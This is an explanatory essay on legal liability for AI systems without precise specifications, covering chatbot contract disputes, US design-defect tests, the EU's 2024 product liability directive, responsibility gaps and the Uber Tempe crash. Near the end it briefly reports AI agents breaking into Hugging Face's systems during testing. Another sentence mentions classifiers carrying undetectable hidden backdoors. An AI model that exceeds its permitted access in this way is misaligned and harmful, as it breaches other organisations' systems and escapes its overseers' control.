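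A tailor can check cloth by holding it against a sample, but it is harder to tell whether a chatbot's answer about refunds matches a sample answer about parking. The buyer may have liked the sample because it was brief, while the supplier thought its politeness was what mattered.

Using a whole system as the sample partly solves this. The supplier keeps the version it demonstrated, and both sides agree that the delivered version must be at least as good. In a dispute, they give both versions the same 100 new questions, and judges who don't know which version is which pick the better answer to each. Two equally good versions would usually win between 40 and 60 times each, so a delivered version that wins only 25 is almost certainly worse. The comparison doesn't show that either version is good enough. American courts disagree about when software counts as goods, so the contract should state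 the warranty rather than rely on the Code.

### A dispute over a chatbot

Suppose a hotel chain orders a chatbot to answer guests' questions, with payment due "when the hotel is satisfied". The chain refuses the finished chatbot. Its manager says the answers don't sound like the hotel, but can't explain why.

Under the test from the portrait case, the supplier gets nothing if the manager is sincere. The supplier could look for evidence of bad faith, such as an email showing that the hotel had run out of money. It could also mix the chatbot's answers with some that the hotel's staff wrote, and ask the manager to judge them all without knowing which are which. If the manager rejects the staff's answers as often as the chatbot's, the complaint is probably not about the chatbot, though the manager may still be sincere.

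Under section 228, the court would first ask whether it could tell what would satisfy a reasonable hotel, and for most of a chatbot's work it could. If one answer in ten gives the wrong room price, any hotel would object, and the supplier can't defend itself by saying that the contract never mentioned prices. If the answers are accurate and polite, the supplier will probably win. The manager's complaint about style is harder to assess because a chatbot, like Brewer's chair, has a style as well as a use. A hotel that wants the final say about style should put that in the contract. The contract can also set a measurable target for accuracy and name the person who will judge the style.

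The reasonable-person test can therefore fill in much of what the parties left out. A carmaker that orders a pedestrian detector could refuse one that misses everybody in a wheelchair, even if the contract only used the word "pedestrians". The test helps less with the child on the toy tractor, because reasonable carmakers might disagree. A jury would still have to decide, and neither side could have predicted its answer when they signed the contract.

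Some contracts may name an AI grader as the judge. The rules about architects depend on honesty and proper inspection, and nobody can sensibly ask whether a model was honest. The parties would have to agree which version of the grader to use, what instructions to give it, and when a person may overrule it.

### Injuries to strangers

The worker in the manhole has no contract with the carmaker. In the United States, someone injured by a product can sue its manufacturer for negligence, by showing that it took too little care, or can try to show that the product was defective. Most states recognise defects in manufacturing, in design, and in instructions or warnings. Courts use two main tests for a defective design:

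- **The consumer-expectation test** asks whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. It became widely known through the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* of 1965.
- **The risk-utility test** asks whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits. In many states, the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

Jurors can apply the first test without any specification. They know that a car should not drive into somebody on a zebra crossing in daylight, just as they know that a bottle should not explode. The test works less well for unfamiliar dangers. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a woman's car had crumpled in a collision and injured her ankles. The California Supreme Court held that people do not learn from ordinary experience how a car's frame should behave in that kind of crash, so the jury needed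 to hear experts and weigh risks against benefits. The first test suits some driverless car cases but not others, because jurors know how a careful driver behaves, but few know how a car should respond when a lidar signal disappears for half a second.

The risk-utility test doesn't need a specification either, but it does need an alternative to compare with the actual design. Suppose the worker's lawyers show that the carmaker could have added 5,000 staged pictures of people in manholes to the training data for $200,000, and that the new detector would have stopped the car in time. If the new detector performs just as well on everything else, a jury would probably find the original design defective. If it also brakes for every open manhole, causing rear-end collisions, the comparison is much closer. The lawyers may have to train and test a second detector to find out, which few injured people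 can afford. California makes this easier because, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The missing specification matters most for manufacturing defects. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the manufacturer took every possible care. If a brake pad is two millimetres thinner than the drawing requires, the injured person can prove the defect with the pad and the drawing. But nobody has written down which camera images a detector should label "pedestrian". A detector that misses the worker may be the one the carmaker meant to install, so the lawyers have to argue that the design itself was defective.

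### The new EU directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive. It applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, and the old directive still covers earlier ones. As first published, the new directive covered products launched after 9 December and the old one covered those launched before it, so neither covered a product launched on that day. Legislators corrected this specification gap in May 2026.

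Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than "a person is entitled to expect". According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the directive, this means what the public at large is entitled to expect, whatever the particular victim expected. A court has to consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every conceivable danger in the manual.

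None of this requires a specification, and the victim does not have to show that anybody was careless. A court could decide that the public is entitled to expect a car to stop for a road worker in a manhole, even if nobody at the carmaker had considered that situation. Judges would be recognising an unacceptable result without a rule that defines it in advance, as the carmaker's testers do.

Several provisions deal directly with software and learning:

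- Software counts as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.
- Courts must consider how a product's ability to go on learning affects its safety. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes.
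- Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. They can't use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within their control.
- If an update or continued learning changes a product substantially, the law treats it as a new product from that moment. This restarts the ten-year period within which victims must normally bring a claim.

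The victim still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Once the victim has presented a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

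Another presumption, which may matter most for AI, applies when technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. The victim then has to show only that a defect is likely. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a victim who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

### Where a missing specification still makes proof harder

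Some of the directive's help for victims depends on written rules or records. A court can order a company to disclose only evidence it has, and a carmaker that never defined "pedestrian" has no definition to disclose. The court may make the carmaker compile existing evidence into a new document, such as a table of the detector's errors, but that document can't include a decision the engineers never made. A company might conclude that it is safer to write down as little as possible. The law partly prevents this by treating a product that lacks legally required logging as breaking a safety rule.

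The presumption that applies when a safety rule is broken also helps victims only if there is a rule. If a regulation required cars to stop for people in wheelchairs, a victim in a wheelchair could rely on it. Without such a rule, the court has to decide what the public is entitled to expect.

Defectiveness is particularly hard to judge when a system fails rarely and unpredictably. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000, and careful human drivers miss two. The text of the directive would allow a court to decide either way. The court could say that the public is entitled to expect only a car that is safer than a human driver, so the car was not defective. Or it could say that the public is entitled to expect a car to stop for a person in plain view, however good its average is.

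An English case from 2001, *A v National Blood Authority*, supports the stricter view. Patients who had received blood infected with hepatitis C sued under the 1985 directive, which used a similar test. Doctors knew that a small share of donated blood carried the virus but had no way to tell which bags. The judge held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood and that the infected bags were defective. Later English judges have put more weight on a product's benefits and on whether its risks were avoidable, so a carmaker could argue both points in its defence.

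A manufacturer also has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although EU countries may remove this defence. It does not protect a manufacturer that failed to think of a case anyone could have tested, such as a child on a toy tractor in front of the car. The defence is more promising for a carmaker that unknowingly bought a classifier with a hidden flaw of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues proved no feasible testing could find.

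The directive also leaves out many kinds of harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or lost data. A hotel that lost income because a chatbot quoted the wrong prices would have to rely on other laws, and so would somebody claiming discrimination because an AI system unfairly rejected their job application.

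### Is there a liability gap?

Burton and colleagues, who described the "semantic gap" in specifications for autonomous systems, argue that English law also has a liability gap. Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay if its delivery driver carelessly injures a pedestrian, even if it chose and trained the driver well. This applies only if the driver has committed a tort, a civil wrong. A machine can't commit a tort because it is not a legal person, so an employer that replaces the driver with a delivery robot avoids this kind of liability. The pedestrian can then sue the employer only for the employer's own carelessness, which is hard to prove if it followed the manufacturer's instructions.

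The pedestrian can also sue the manufacturer, but Burton and colleagues think much of the liability gap would remain. English product liability law, which comes from the 1985 directive, probably doesn't cover software delivered over the internet, and it exempts manufacturers from liability for defects that arise after the sale. To win a negligence claim, the pedestrian must prove that the manufacturer should have foreseen the danger, which is difficult when nobody could specify everything the robot might meet. This may create an incentive to replace people with machines even where the machines are more dangerous.

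They propose treating the machine as a person for one purpose only, making its user liable. If a robot does something that would have been negligent for a human worker, the company using it pays, as it would for an employee. Their aim, which they call "tech neutrality," is for the law to encourage a new technology only if it is safer than the old one. The robot would not gain rights or own property.

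This proposal also avoids the need for a specification, because courts have long experience of judging whether a person drove carelessly. Even a company whose robots injured 80 per cent fewer people than its drivers had would pay for most of the remaining injuries, just as it would if an excellent driver made one careless mistake. But its total bill would fall by roughly 80 per cent, which would give it good reason to switch to robots. The comparison with people is harder for tasks that no person has done, such as coordinating a thousand robots.

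The British Parliament has already dealt with part of the problem. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car must compensate the people it injures. Burton and colleagues point out that the Act does not cover other autonomous systems. The new EU directive removes two of their objections by covering software in every form and most defects that arise from later updates. It doesn't apply in England, and it places liability on manufacturers rather than on the companies that use their machines.

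### Is anybody to blame?

Even if someone pays, it may be unclear whether anybody deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because no one has enough control over what they do. Burton and colleagues explain this gap with two conditions that go back to Aristotle. People are responsible for an action only if they had control over it and understood what they were doing and what would probably follow. A designer who could neither write down what a car should do nor predict what it would do may fail both conditions, although ignorance that results from negligence is no excuse.

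Burton and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap with reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Engineers, lawyers and others with no financial interest in the answer judge difficult cases, some of which can come from simulations, such as whether a car may cross a solid white line to get around an obstacle. They compare their verdicts with their general principles and revise whichever seems less convincing until the two are consistent. The designers then better understand what they are asking the car to do, and so have a stronger claim to responsibility for it. The method does not help with events after the design is finished, and the group may never agree.

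Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technologies. People hold one another responsible in several ways, such as blaming, demanding an explanation, or expecting somebody to put things right. A simpler objection is that nobody has to release a system they can't predict. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even if they couldn't have predicted which child it would bite.

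The dog owner's case is easy because anyone could see the danger. The disagreement is about what developers could have known. If a carmaker tested thoroughly, published its results and reduced deaths, it is hard to blame anyone for a failure that no reasonable test would have found. Matthias would call this a responsibility gap, while others would call it an accident. If a few hours' thought would have revealed the problem, there is no gap, even if the machine learned the behavior on its own.

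### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its report in 2019. It reconstructs the last seconds before the crash:

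1. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle.
2. Over the next few seconds, it switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement when predicting where she would go next. It also assumed that anything labelled "other" would stay where it was.
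3. With 1.2 seconds left, it recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait for one second in such situations, to avoid braking hard for false alarms.
4. It sounded an alarm and began to slow the car with 0.2 seconds left.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second, and was roughly 110 metres away when the radar detected Herzberg. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs less than 30 metres to stop from that speed.

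The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for people crossing the road away from a marked crossing, and it did not expect a pedestrian there to be heading for the other side. This most serious omission was easy to put into words, since any driving instructor could have told Uber that people cross roads wherever they like. Defining "pedestrian" is harder, and a person pushing a bicycle is one of the awkward cases, but the car only had to keep track of something moving steadily into its path, whether Herzberg counted as a pedestrian or a cyclist.

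Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking so that it and Uber's own driving system would not interfere with each other. Uber relied on the operator to prevent a crash, but some months before it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Vasquez, the operator, was looking at a phone for much of the journey.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash, as did Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. The NTSB's job is to prevent accidents, and its findings do not determine legal liability.

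Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on terms it did not disclose. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation. No court ruled on whether the software was defective.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" to describe people in Vasquez's position, who take the blame for a system they have little control over. The description fits only partly, since Vasquez could have braked and had agreed to watch the road. But Uber's engineers had decided what the software would ignore, and its managers knew that people lose concentration when a machine does the driving. Responsibility was hard to divide among the people who could have prevented the crash,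 and criminal liability fell entirely on the person in the driver's seat, which is empty in today's driverless taxis.

### The EU's abandoned AI liability law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company had broken a legal duty meant to prevent the harm, courts would in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The victim would still have had to show which duty the company had broken, so the proposal offered less help where nobody had written the standard down. But it would have covered some harms that the product liability directive leaves out, such as discrimination, and it would have applied to claims against the users of AI systems as well as their makers.

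The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law. In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring it back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force, and accused the other side of "screaming for more regulation".

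The Commission's position is similar to Kokalari's. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. But Axel Voss, a centre-right member of the Parliament, has criticised how the Commission enforces it.

The debate revived partly because AI agents had got into other organisations' computers during testing. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. The new product liability directive would be little help to such a company, because it compensates only individuals and lets a developer avoid liability by proving that it had neither put the product on the market nor put it into service. Van Sparrentak therefore wants a new law to cover testing and development.

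The AI Act does not fill this gap either. It lets regulators demand information and impose fines, which may prevent some harm, but it gives victims no right to compensation. A better argument against a new law is that victims can already sue for negligence under national law, and the new product liability directive has yet to be tried in court. Waiting a few years would show where claims fail, but people whose claims failed in the meantime would go uncompensated.
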